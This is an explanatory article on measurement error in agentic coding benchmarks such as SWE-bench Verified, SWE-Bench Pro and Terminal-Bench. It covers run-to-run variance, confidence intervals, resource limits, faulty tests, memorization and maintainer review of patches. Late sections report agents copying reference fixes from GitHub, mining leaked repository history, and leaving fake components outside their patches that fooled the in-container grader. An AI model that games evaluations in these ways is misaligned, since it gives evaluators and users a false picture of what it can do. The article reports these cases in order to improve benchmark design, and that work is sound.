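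In all six rows, scores varied at least as much at temperature 0 as at the recommended temperature. DeepSWE's score also fell by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, because it changes the behaviour being measured. It can also turn random variation between runs into fixed differences between tasks. A model that solves one task 60% of the time and another 40% of the time might, at temperature 0, always solve the first and never the second. Repeated runs would then agree, but the score would depend more heavily on which tasks the benchmark included.

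### How a small difference grows

Even at temperature 0, where a model should always pick the most likely next token, the same input can produce different outputs. A provider's servers process many requests together in batches, and Willison (2025) summarizes an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab that the batch size changes with the load on the servers. A different batch size can slightly change how the arithmetic rounds, which can change the model's choice between two tokens that are almost equally likely. The model chooses each token based on all the text before it, so one different token can change the rest of the output.

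Bjarnason and colleagues found that pairs of DeepSWE runs in nano-agent typically began to differ very early. The median first difference was at token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature 0.

In one example from Django, the task was to let programmers loop directly over a `Paginator`, the class that splits long lists into pages. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. Then one continued with a plan to search for the class, and the other with a plan to check the Django source code. The first run guessed the right file and searched only there, but it failed because it inserted the new method in the wrong place and broke the Python syntax. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

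Nearly all runs diverge early, including pairs that end with the same result, so early divergence doesn't show how often the verdict changes. *WatchPoint* (2026), a benchmark of web development tasks, compares an agent working alone with the same agent helped by a simulated user. The user steps in only after the first attempt fails, so the first attempts should be identical. At temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) still changed between pass and fail. Changes in opposite directions cancel in the average, so the overall score moves much less. If 11.5% of verdicts changed on a benchmark of 500 independent tasks, the difference between two runs' scores would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.115/500}$, or 1.5 points.

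Bjarnason and colleagues expect variation to increase as tasks get longer, because small differences have more time to grow. That seems right for the agent's actions, but its score may not vary more. An agent that always fails a very long task scores zero every time, however much its attempts differ. Tasks the agent solves about half the time add the most variation to its score.

### At least once, or every time

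Pass@k rises with more attempts because only one has to succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer service agents, introduced the opposite measure, the chance that all $k$ runs succeed. Researchers write it pass^k. With $c$ successes in $n$ runs of a task, the estimate is

$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over the tasks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time and gets three runs. The chance that all three succeed is $0.75^3$, or 42%. The chance that at least one does is $1-0.25^3$, or 98%. The 98% figure answers whether the agent can find a solution if someone can recognize it among three attempts. The 42% figure answers whether a user can count on the agent to succeed every time.

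The chance of success on a benchmark differs from task to task. Devstral-2 in nano-agent had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. With a 63.5% chance on every task, its pass@5 would have been over 99% and its pass^5 about 10%. So it must solve many tasks almost always and many others almost never.

A pass^5 of 49% means a roughly even chance of solving the same task on all five attempts, not of solving five different tasks in a row. For five different tasks picked at random, Devstral-2's chance of solving them all is about $0.635^5$, the same 10% figure as before.

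Extra attempts can improve a result even when they are too few to rank agents. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They tested three scaffolds with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. The score was the chance that the program would rank a late flight above an on-time one. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 difference between the average scores of the best and worst pairings. Comparisons based on three runs per pairing put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time. But a user who made three attempts, discarded any that broke the rules and kept the best of the rest typically gained 0.0081 over a single attempt. This worked because the user had labelled data for checking each attempt.

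### The margin around a score

A single score on $N$ tasks has a standard error, which measures how far it would typically fall from the agent's true rate on tasks of that kind. For a pass rate $\hat p$ it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}}$$

A pass rate of 74% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.96 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.8 points, each way, from about 70% to 78%. If evaluators repeated the test many times with new tasks, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate.

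The same formula fails on small samples. Gemini 3 Pro completed 3 of 30 FeatureBench tasks with a 500-turn cap, and the formula gives an interval from −0.7% to 20.7%, although a pass rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval avoids this by collecting all the true rates that would make the observed result reasonably likely:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2N}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}+\frac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{N}}$$

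The 95% Wilson interval ($z=1.96$) for a pass rate of 3 out of 30 runs from 3.5% to 25.6%. For the 2 out of 30 that the model completed with a 100-turn cap, the interval runs from 1.8% to 21.3%. These results are consistent with the higher cap helping, hurting or making no difference.

Both formulas include variation from task selection and from luck within a run, because the variance of a pass-or-fail score is the sum of the two. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the total standard error is 2.15 points. Based on the ten runs, luck contributes about 1.1 points and task selection about 1.85 (their squares add up to the square of the total). Averaging ten runs therefore reduces the total only to about 1.9 points. Treating the ten runs as 5,000 separate tasks would give 0.7, which is much too small.

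The selection of tasks doesn't matter to someone who cares only about the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Most readers want to know how the agent would do on other software, and the interval may be too narrow for that. It assumes that the tasks are independent, but nearly half of them come from Django, and an agent that knows Django well will do better on many of those. Miller found that accounting for related questions could triple the standard error on reading tests with several questions about each passage.

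### Two agents on the same tasks

Suppose a second agent scores 71% on the same 500 tasks. Treating the two scores as separate samples gives their difference a standard error of 2.8 points, so the three-point lead could easily be chance. But both agents faced the same easy and hard tasks, so an evaluator can compare them task by task. The tasks that both solve or both fail show no difference between them. If the agents disagree on a share $D$ of tasks and their scores differ by $\Delta$, the standard error of the difference is

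$$\sqrt{\frac{D-\Delta^2}{N}}$$

| Tasks on which the agents disagree | Standard error (points) | 95% interval for the three-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (what unrelated results would give) | 2.8 | −2.5 to 8.5 |
| 95 | 1.9 | −0.8 to 6.8 |
| 45 | 1.3 | 0.4 to 5.6 |

The middle row is the most realistic. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single score, which corresponds here to about 95 disagreements. Pairing narrows the interval by about a third, but not enough to establish a three-point lead. The last row would be unusual with one run per agent, since even two runs of the same agent would disagree on about 57 of 500 tasks at WatchPoint's rate.

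McNemar's test uses the same idea. It counts only the tasks that one entry solved and the other didn't, and calculates how often a fair coin would split them so unevenly. Liu and colleagues applied it to the top thirty entries on SWE-bench Verified and found no significant difference, at the usual 5% level, within any of the 29 neighbouring pairs. On the full SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks and entries with scores much further apart, they found a significant difference in 14 of 23 pairs. Failing to find a difference between two entries doesn't show that they are equal. The first may be indistinguishable from the second, and the second from the third, while the first is clearly better than the third.

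Testing every pair of entries can instead produce false differences. Thirty entries make 435 pairs, and if all thirty were equally good, testing at the 5% level would give about 22 significant differences by chance. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes software that corrects for this. In a ranking of nine models on a 14,042-question knowledge test, three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not statistically significant after the correction.

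Repeated runs help much more when comparing two agents task by task than when measuring one agent's score. If the same tasks are hard for both agents, differences in task difficulty mostly cancel. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from random variation between runs, which averaging reduces. Wang shows this with two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified. With one result per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, below the usual 1.96 threshold for statistical significance. Averaging results from five consecutive stages of training raised it to 3.5.

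Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs an evaluator needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two agents. With their median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference takes 9 runs of each agent, and a one-point difference takes 36. The calculation covers only random variation between runs, so that many runs can show which agent is better only on those 500 tasks. A claim about other tasks also has to allow for the differences between tasks that don't cancel when the two agents are compared.

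### When the machine changes the result

Anthropic noticed in early 2026 that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. Terminal-Bench covers a broader range of command-line work than SWE-bench, and its tasks have included building the Linux kernel and training a machine-learning model as well as ordinary programming. Each task has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system killed any container that exceeded this amount, while the leaderboard used a provider that tolerated brief excesses.

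In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, Anthropic ran one Claude model in one scaffold under six resource settings, from strictly enforced limits to no limits. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than with strictly enforced ones, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

Up to about three times the recommended resources, extra memory mainly prevented spurious crashes. The share of runs lost to infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score rose by less than 2 points, which was within the noise, because most of the runs that no longer crashed still failed the task.

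Beyond that level, extra memory let agents use approaches that the limits had ruled out. Between three times the recommendation and no limit, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every run that avoided an infrastructure error had passed, that would explain less than half of the gain. One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some models begin by installing a large set of Python data-science libraries. This works with plenty of memory, but under strict limits the container runs out before the agent has written any code. Other models write the mathematics themselves using Python's standard library, which takes far less memory. The memory limit therefore affects how models compare, with tighter limits favouring those that use less memory.

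The effect on SWE-bench was smaller. With five times the baseline memory, the score on 227 tasks rose by 1.54 points, averaged over ten runs per task. Anthropic gives no margin of error. If scores varied between runs about as much as Devstral-2's did, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the increase is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 1.54.

Repeating a test on the same machine can't remove this error, because every run has the same limits. Anthropic recommends specifying both a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the system kills the container. Evaluators should set the two so that scores at either level are within noise of each other. This is easy to achieve on a small benchmark, because the noise can hide a real difference of a point or two. Anthropic also advises being sceptical of leads below 3 points unless both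 tests used the same documented setup. Its staff have seen scores change with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, but they have not measured this.

### How Terminal-Bench reset its limits

Terminal-Bench 4.0's maintainers followed Anthropic's method, running the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than they expected agents to need, then choosing limits that did not affect the scores. According to Terminal-Bench, every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. Claude Sonnet 5 had sometimes run out of time or exceeded its output limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

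Generous limits make the score a better measure of what an agent can eventually do, but they remove most of the reward for speed. An agent that finishes in 20 minutes gets the same credit as one that takes seven hours, so evaluations have to report the time and cost of each run separately.

The maintainers also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. Two of the eight had become too easy, which the maintainers define as every current model solving the task five times out of five. Two others had public solutions, two led models to refuse, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

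Version numbers now show which old results remain usable. When the first number changes, the tasks or the agents' resources have changed, so evaluators must run the agents again. When the second changes, they need only regrade the saved work, and when the third changes, the old results stand. The new limits made this release 4.0 instead of 3.1, so scores from 3.0 can't be carried over.

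## When the tests give the wrong verdict

Repeating a run can't expose a faulty test, because the test will give the same wrong verdict again. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* defines a valid task as one where every solution that satisfies the request passes and every other solution fails. Tests can fall short of this by rejecting correct patches, accepting incorrect ones, or both.

Suppose an agent writes a correct patch on a share $s$ of the tasks. The tests reject a share $a$ of its correct patches and accept a share $b$ of its incorrect ones. The benchmark then reports a pass rate of

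$$p = s(1-a) + (1-s)\,b$$

The first term is the correct patches that pass and the second is the incorrect patches that pass. The reported rate differs from the true one by

$$p - s = (1-s)\,b - s\,a$$

If the two parts are equal, the total is exactly right, but the share of wrong verdicts is their sum and can still be large. The table uses invented error rates of $a = 10\%$ and $b = 15\%$ on 1,000 tasks.

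| True success rate | Correct patches rejected | Incorrect patches accepted | Reported pass rate | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 120 | 30.0% | 140 |
| 60% | 60 | 60 | 60.0% | 120 |
| 90% | 90 | 15 | 82.5% | 105 |

The middle agent's score is correct, although 120 of its 1,000 verdicts are wrong. The errors raise the weak agent's score and lower the strong agent's, which narrows the gap between them. Each point of true improvement adds only $1-a-b$, or 0.75 points, to the score, and a perfect agent would score 90%.

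If we knew $a$, the share of correct patches that the tests reject, and $b$, the share of incorrect patches that they accept, we could calculate the true success rate from the measured pass rate $p$ as $s = (p-b)/(1-a-b)$. But $a$ and $b$ differ between agents. For example, a test that requires a function name the request never mentions will reject nearly every correct patch except those from a model that has already seen the reference patch.

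### How a task goes wrong

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from pylint, a program that checks Python code. A user wanted pylint's diagram tool to read type hints. The developers' fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by that name. A patch that does the same job with a differently named function fails with an import error. SWE-bench's filter should have removed such tasks, but it evidently missed this one.

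A request can also cover less than the tests do. One SymPy pull request fixed three problems with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The task's request describes only one of them, and agents that fix that problem correctly often fail the tests for the other two.

Sometimes the request and the tests contradict each other. In a SWE-Bench Pro task from the `webclients` repository, the request specifies a function that takes an `Element`, but the test passes it a `Document`, which is a different kind of object in browser code. An agent that follows the request literally can fail the test as a result.

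Other tests check too little. A SWE-Bench Pro task from flipt requires a new cache, a store of recently used data. The tests cover only error cases, so a cache that never stores anything passes.

Sometimes it is less clear that the tests missed something. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) discusses a Django task about passing a database password to another program. The reference patch converts the password to text with `str()`, which matters only if someone has entered it as a number. The original test uses a text password, so 25 agent patches without the conversion passed. Yu and colleagues count all 25 as wrong. But the request, as they summarize it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so a test for them could itself enforce an unstated detail.

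The grader can give the wrong verdict even when the request and tests are sound. In another flipt task, a correct solution has to update a sample settings file that the hidden tests also change. The old SWE-Bench Pro grader could not apply its tests on top of the agent's edit, so it marked the patch as failed without running them.

Some requests give away the answer. A SWE-Bench Pro request for tutanota, an email program, specified which block of code to edit. Such a task can still be valid by the definition above, but passing it shows less about the agent's ability. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier manual check of SWE-bench, which found that for about a third of successful patches, the solution was already in the issue text or comments.

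### Passes that stronger tests take away

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) searched for weak tests automatically. The researchers gave GPT-4o the request, the code and the existing tests. The model picked where new tests belonged, first by file, then by function and line, and wrote the tests. The researchers ran these on the reference patch and on agents' patches that had already passed. Whenever an agent's patch behaved differently from the reference patch, two of the researchers reviewed the case by hand.

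One task asked agents to make the curve-fitting function in seaborn, a plotting library, handle missing data. The original test deletes values from both columns of data at once. An IBM agent's patch passed this test but raised an error when only one column had a missing value.

The researchers found inadequate tests for 23 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite and 26 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. On those tasks, the new tests rejected 170 of the 599 patches that had passed the original tests in Lite (28%) and 92 of 584 in Verified (16%).

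They also found faults in the part of the grader that reads test logs. In one Django log, a test's name appears on one line and its description on the next. The grader recorded the description, "Regression for #9362", as the name. Errors like this affected the test lists of 271 tasks in Verified, more than half, but correcting them changed only 79 passes to failures in Verified and 64 in Lite. Most of the misread names didn't affect the verdict, presumably because the grader misread them the same way every time.

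With both corrections, 345 passes became failures, 176 in Lite and 169 in Verified. This changed the rank of 18 of 44 leaderboard entries in Lite and 11 of 45 in Verified, though the scores moved little. Amazon's agent had led devlo's on Verified by 55.0% to 54.2%, and after the corrections both had 53.6%.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of the developers' test files, not only those SWE-bench uses, on 877 passing patches from three agents. Sixty-eight patches (7.8%) failed. The researchers then had a model try to write tests that would give different results on the agent's patch and the reference patch, and found such tests for 260 of the 877.

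In one example, SymPy raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created a point with real coordinates while automatic evaluation was off. The reference patch corrects the check for imaginary numbers. The agent's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off, so SymPy also accepts points that do have imaginary coordinates.

A patch that behaves differently from the reference isn't always wrong. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. Counting only those judged incorrect, they estimate that 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which inflates the agents' scores by about six points. If all the uncertain patches were wrong too, the same calculation would give about 31%.

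The SWE-ABS project produced the largest reduction in scores. It first had a model write tests for code that was related to the fix but not covered by existing tests. Then a model wrote subtly wrong versions of the reference patch and added a test to catch each one that passed. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches (19.8%) from the top 30 entries on SWE-bench Verified. The leading entry's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same patches.

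Wu, Feng and colleagues point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) that adding tests to a fixed set of patches can only turn passes into failures. A lower score therefore doesn't show that the new tests are right. The SWE-ABS researchers checked their tests by hand and revised or removed those that enforced peculiarities of the reference patch, which affected 53 of the 500 tasks. But these 53 tasks still account for almost a quarter of the rejections (501 of 2,184), so some of the revised tests are probably still too strict. Without those tasks, the average drop in score is 11.2 points instead of 14.6.

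Wu and colleagues also describe an older experiment on Java bugs that shows how often generated tests raise false alarms. The tests flagged 16 of 257 patches that people had labelled correct. Inspection showed that ten of the 16 were wrong and that the tests had wrongly flagged the other six.

Between a tenth and a fifth of the patches that pass on SWE-bench Verified should probably have failed. Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. On 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, where agents originally scored much lower, the SWE-ABS tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points. All three teams checked only patches that had passed, so they could find only errors that inflate scores.

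### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI looked for the opposite error. It started with 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

- 35.5% had tests that enforced details of the implementation, as in the pylint task;
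- 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the request didn't describe, as in the SymPy task with three fixes;
- 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to those difficult tasks and amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. OpenAI did not audit the other 362, but o3 solved them consistently, so their tests are unlikely to reject many correct patches, though they may well accept incorrect ones. The 16.4% is therefore a reasonable estimate of the share of tasks whose tests reject correct patches, but not of the share whose tests accept incorrect ones.

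If no agent could pass any of the 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so progress may have slowed partly because few sound tasks were left to solve.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly specify. The model's reasoning included a guess that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had learned about the change in training. The company stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

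Five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation. Leading models' scores on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI's coding agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this review identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

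The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little. The engineers named this as the most common fault on 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent review on 4.1%. Both reviews covered only the tasks the filter had flagged, so they could have missed such tests in other tasks.

A benchmark with 30% broken tasks doesn't necessarily limit scores to 70%, and models had already scored higher than that. Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests are weak. On others, a model may guess the missing detail or have memorized it.

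### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

In October 2026, a team from Scale AI and Reflection AI released a repaired version, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. After two earlier rounds of repairs, the team had an agent compare each request with its tests and reference patch. They also ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on every task, each in two scaffolds, and had a model judge whether the agent or the task caused each failure. These audits flagged 200 tasks.

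Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the flags. If the tests checked behaviour that the request left out, the engineers were allowed to add it to the request, but not to explain how the reference patch achieved it. They did not change tests to match requests. A second engineer, who had never seen the original task or the reference patch, then wrote a solution from the revised request. The team accepted the revision only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

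A final review then extended the repairs to the rest of the benchmark. The table counts each task once, under its main defect.

| Defect | Tasks repaired | Tasks removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the request doesn't state | 119 | 22 |
| Request contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Request gives away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
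| Grader or container is faulty | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| **Total** | **391** | **89** |

The team removed most of the tasks with weak tests because the engineers weren't writing new tests. They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%), more than twice as many as OpenAI estimated were broken. About half of the 480 had faults in the grader or container, and many of those faults would have changed a verdict only occasionally. The first four rows add up to 212 tasks (29%), which is very close to OpenAI's estimate, although the two audits may have identified different tasks.

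On the 642 tasks that remain, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code scores 99.4%, failing four. The lowest-scoring of the 11 systems tested, Claude Haiku 5.5 in mini-SWE-agent, scores 87.2%. Each task is solved by at least one system, so none is impossible.

To separate the systems more clearly, the team selected 51 hard tasks that at least two of five model families had failed. Scores on these range from 52.9% to 98.0%. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash do about equally well on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solves 46 of the hard ones and Gemini solves 30. Scores on the hard tasks are lower partly because the team chose them from past failures. After choosing the tasks, the team also revised the requests for 39 of them, which may have made some easier.

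The jump to 99.4% suggests that flaws in the benchmark caused many earlier failures, and for some this can be shown directly. The grader's trouble with the flipt settings file and similar conflicts caused 44 failed runs in total for Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 before the repair, and none after it. No configuration tested on the old version had solved 18 of the 27 requests that the team repaired and followed up. In one of them, from a security scanner called vuls, the hidden test required an application's name without its `.app` ending, which the request hadn't mentioned. After the request was changed to include this requirement, all five systems tested solved the task.

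Several other things changed at the same time. Newer models had come out since OpenAI's audit, and many requests now contained more information. Removing tasks can raise a score by itself. An agent that solves 638 of the 642 remaining tasks but failed all 89 removed ones would have scored 87.3% on the original 731. The real effect is probably smaller, since 33 of the removed tasks had tests that were too easy to pass. The new grading rules also block some ways of cheating, which would lower scores.

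The audit may also have favoured the models whose failures it examined. That advantage can't have been large for GPT-5.6, since GPT-5.6 Sol scores 95.5%, which is lower than the 97.5% for Kimi K3, a model that wasn't part of the audit.

To isolate the effect of repairing a benchmark, *Benchmarks as Software* compares the same 19 agents before and after repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0, where an audit found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks. Scores rose by as much as 12 points after the repairs, but the agents' order hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.96. A defective benchmark can evidently rank agents well even when its scores are a poor measure of how much they can do.

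### Passes from memory

An agent can also pass by reproducing a fix that someone else wrote. Such a patch is correct, so accepting it doesn't count as an error in the formula above. But the pass is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a new bug.

Most SWE-bench fixes were public long before current models were trained. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and for some tasks each model could reproduce the reference patch or exact details of the request. Gemini 3 Flash produced the fix for one Django task, including the numbers of the changed lines, when given only the task's identifier.

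A model that can recite a fix might have solved the bug even without having seen the fix. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much familiarity helps by disguising the repositories. The researchers renamed files, classes and functions throughout, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reworded the requests, reordered functions, and rewrote code near the bug without changing what it did. The agents ran in mini-SWE-agent, with a layer that translated between the disguised names and the real code.

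| Model | Original repositories | Disguised repositories | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

Gemini ran only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorization, so its drop isn't comparable with the others. For the other three models, the new names alone lowered the score by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the request made little or no difference.

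Strange names could make any codebase harder to work with, so Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.3% of them, or 19 tasks, with or without the disguise. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise reduced the model's passes by about a quarter. A similar drop on the new tasks would be only four or five passes, which chance could easily have hidden. The number of actions the model took is better evidence, because the disguise raised it by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but only 8% on the new tasks.

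Much of this familiarity may be with the repositories in general rather than with particular fixes, much as a developer who has worked on Django for years knows where to look. But a company with private code would still benefit less from it than the benchmark score suggests.

In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) left the repositories unchanged and excluded tasks whose fixes were probably in the training data. They first tested whether a model could complete distinctive snippets from a repository, then checked whether the fix was still in the code just before the model's training cutoff. For the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, pass rates were 5% to 12% lower in relative terms on the remaining tasks than on the full set. The top entry passed 78.8% of all 500 tasks and 74.7% of the remaining 174.

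But the remaining tasks were harder. Engineers had estimated that 14% of them would take one to four hours, compared with 8% of the full set. Weighting the leader's results to match the original mix of difficulties gives 77.6%, a drop of 1.2 points instead of 4.1. For OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet, the same adjustment reduces the drop from 8.3 points to 5.3. Memory still appears to help, but less than the published comparison suggests. Wu and colleagues also found that the relative drop shrank from 42.5% for a 2023 model to 5.2% for a 2025 one, so stronger models seem to depend less on having seen the fix.

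### Copied fixes and interference with the grader

Some benchmarks shipped containers whose repository history still included the developers' later changes, so an agent could find a fix during the run without having to remember it. According to *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, removing that history from SWE-Bench Pro lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.5% to 50.6% and GPT-5.4's by 3.3 points.

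*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports the same problem in 300 non-Python tasks. After the researchers removed the later history, none of the eight models scored higher. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. Each score comes from a single run, so a two-point loss could be chance, but all eight models would rarely fail to gain by chance alone.

Models can also find fixes online. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, the V2 team found that a leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the team blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. Its success on the other 114 had depended on copying, except for any it would have failed by chance on another run.

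Chance probably explains few of them. In a separate repair project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, blocking such leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes. If all 114 solutions depended on copying, copying added almost 16 points to the model's score on the 731 tasks. Disqualifying all 351 would have been too harsh, since the model could solve about two-thirds of them without help.

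Some agents also interfered with the grading, perhaps unintentionally. The original SWE-Bench Pro ran its tests in the container where the agent had worked, so software altered there could affect the result. In a few runs with Gemini, Claude Opus 5 and Inkling, the agent couldn't download a component its code needed and left a fake one outside its patch, possibly just to get the code to run. All of these patches passed in the agent's own container and failed in a clean one.

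SWE-Bench Pro V2 now lets the agent connect only to the model it runs on, disables web tools, and removes later fixes from the repository's history. The evaluator grades the patch in both the agent's container and a fresh copy of it. If the two results differ, the evaluator grades the patch twice more in clean containers and takes the majority verdict. The network rule has the drawback of also blocking online documentation, which a developer would normally read.

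A clean container can't reveal a fake component inside the patch, so the team also inspects patches for these. It also can't prevent a model from remembering a fix. *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes that Anthropic screened three versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorization and left out the suspect tasks when it reported scores for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI now favours benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing, and keeping such tasks private makes their solutions less likely to end up in training data.

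## Whether maintainers would accept a patch that passes

Tests check how code behaves. A maintainer reviewing a pull request also has to decide whether the project should keep the code, since other people will have to read and change it. So there are three separate standards for a patch: it passes the tests, it makes the requested change, and a maintainer would merge it.

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, give an example from jsonschema, a C++ project. They work at Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. The request asked for a function called `LOG_WARNING()` that prints warnings to standard error, the channel for error messages, and asked the agent to use it for every warning in the codebase. Some warnings run over several lines. The grading criteria require the whole message to go through the new function, as in this simplified version:

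```
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

`std::cerr` writes directly to standard error, so both versions print the same text in the same place, and any test of the output would pass both. But if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line of the warning would go to the file and the second would still appear on the screen. Under the project's criteria, this is a reason to refuse the patch. It is arguable whether the patch did what was asked, because every warning now starts with the new function, but the second line is also part of the warning and doesn't use it.

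### METR's maintainer study

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often maintainers would merge agents' patches for SWE-bench Verified. Four active maintainers took part, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx and one from pytest (a testing tool). Their projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models in one scaffold.

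The maintainers reviewed 296 agent patches, of which 265 had passed the tests. The other 31 had failed and served as a check on the grader. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and didn't tell the reviewers where any patch came from. The reviewers worked on GitHub, as they would with any pull request, and either accepted each patch or asked for changes and gave a main reason. Two of METR's choices favoured the agents. It told reviewers to ignore missing tests, because the agents had no instructions to write any, and it removed leftover debugging files.

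The maintainers accepted only 32 of the 47 human patches (68%), although all 47 had already been merged. A rejection in this study is therefore weaker evidence against a patch than it sounds. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches 90% of the way to mergeable, so much of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches.

METR adjusts for this by dividing the agents' merge rate by 68%, so an agent whose patches fared as well as the human ones would score 100%. The published gaps and the baseline imply these averages for the five models:

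| Measure | Share of tasks | Gap to the test result |
|---|---|---|
| Patch passed the tests | 57.7% | – |
| Maintainers would merge it | 22.8% | 34.9 points |
| The same, adjusted: 22.8 ÷ 0.68 | 33.5% | 24.2 points |

Maintainers would have merged about 40% of the patches that passed the tests, or 58% after the adjustment. METR summarizes this as about half of the passing patches not being merged.

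The adjusted gap's standard error of 2.7 points assumes that the 68% baseline is exact. The baseline comes from only 47 human patches, and its 95% Wilson interval runs from 54% to 80%. The gap would be about 15 points at the lower end and 29 at the upper end. The baseline may also be somewhat too high, because the human patches are part of the projects' history and a maintainer could have recognized some of them. Neither problem would eliminate the gap, but its exact size is uncertain.

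The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so the result doesn't show whether the project or that reviewer has stricter standards.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, maintainers reviewed the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues, and found that the grader had rejected valid work on one of those issues. METR didn't pick these patches at random, but correcting for that error rate barely changed the results.

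### Why the maintainers said no

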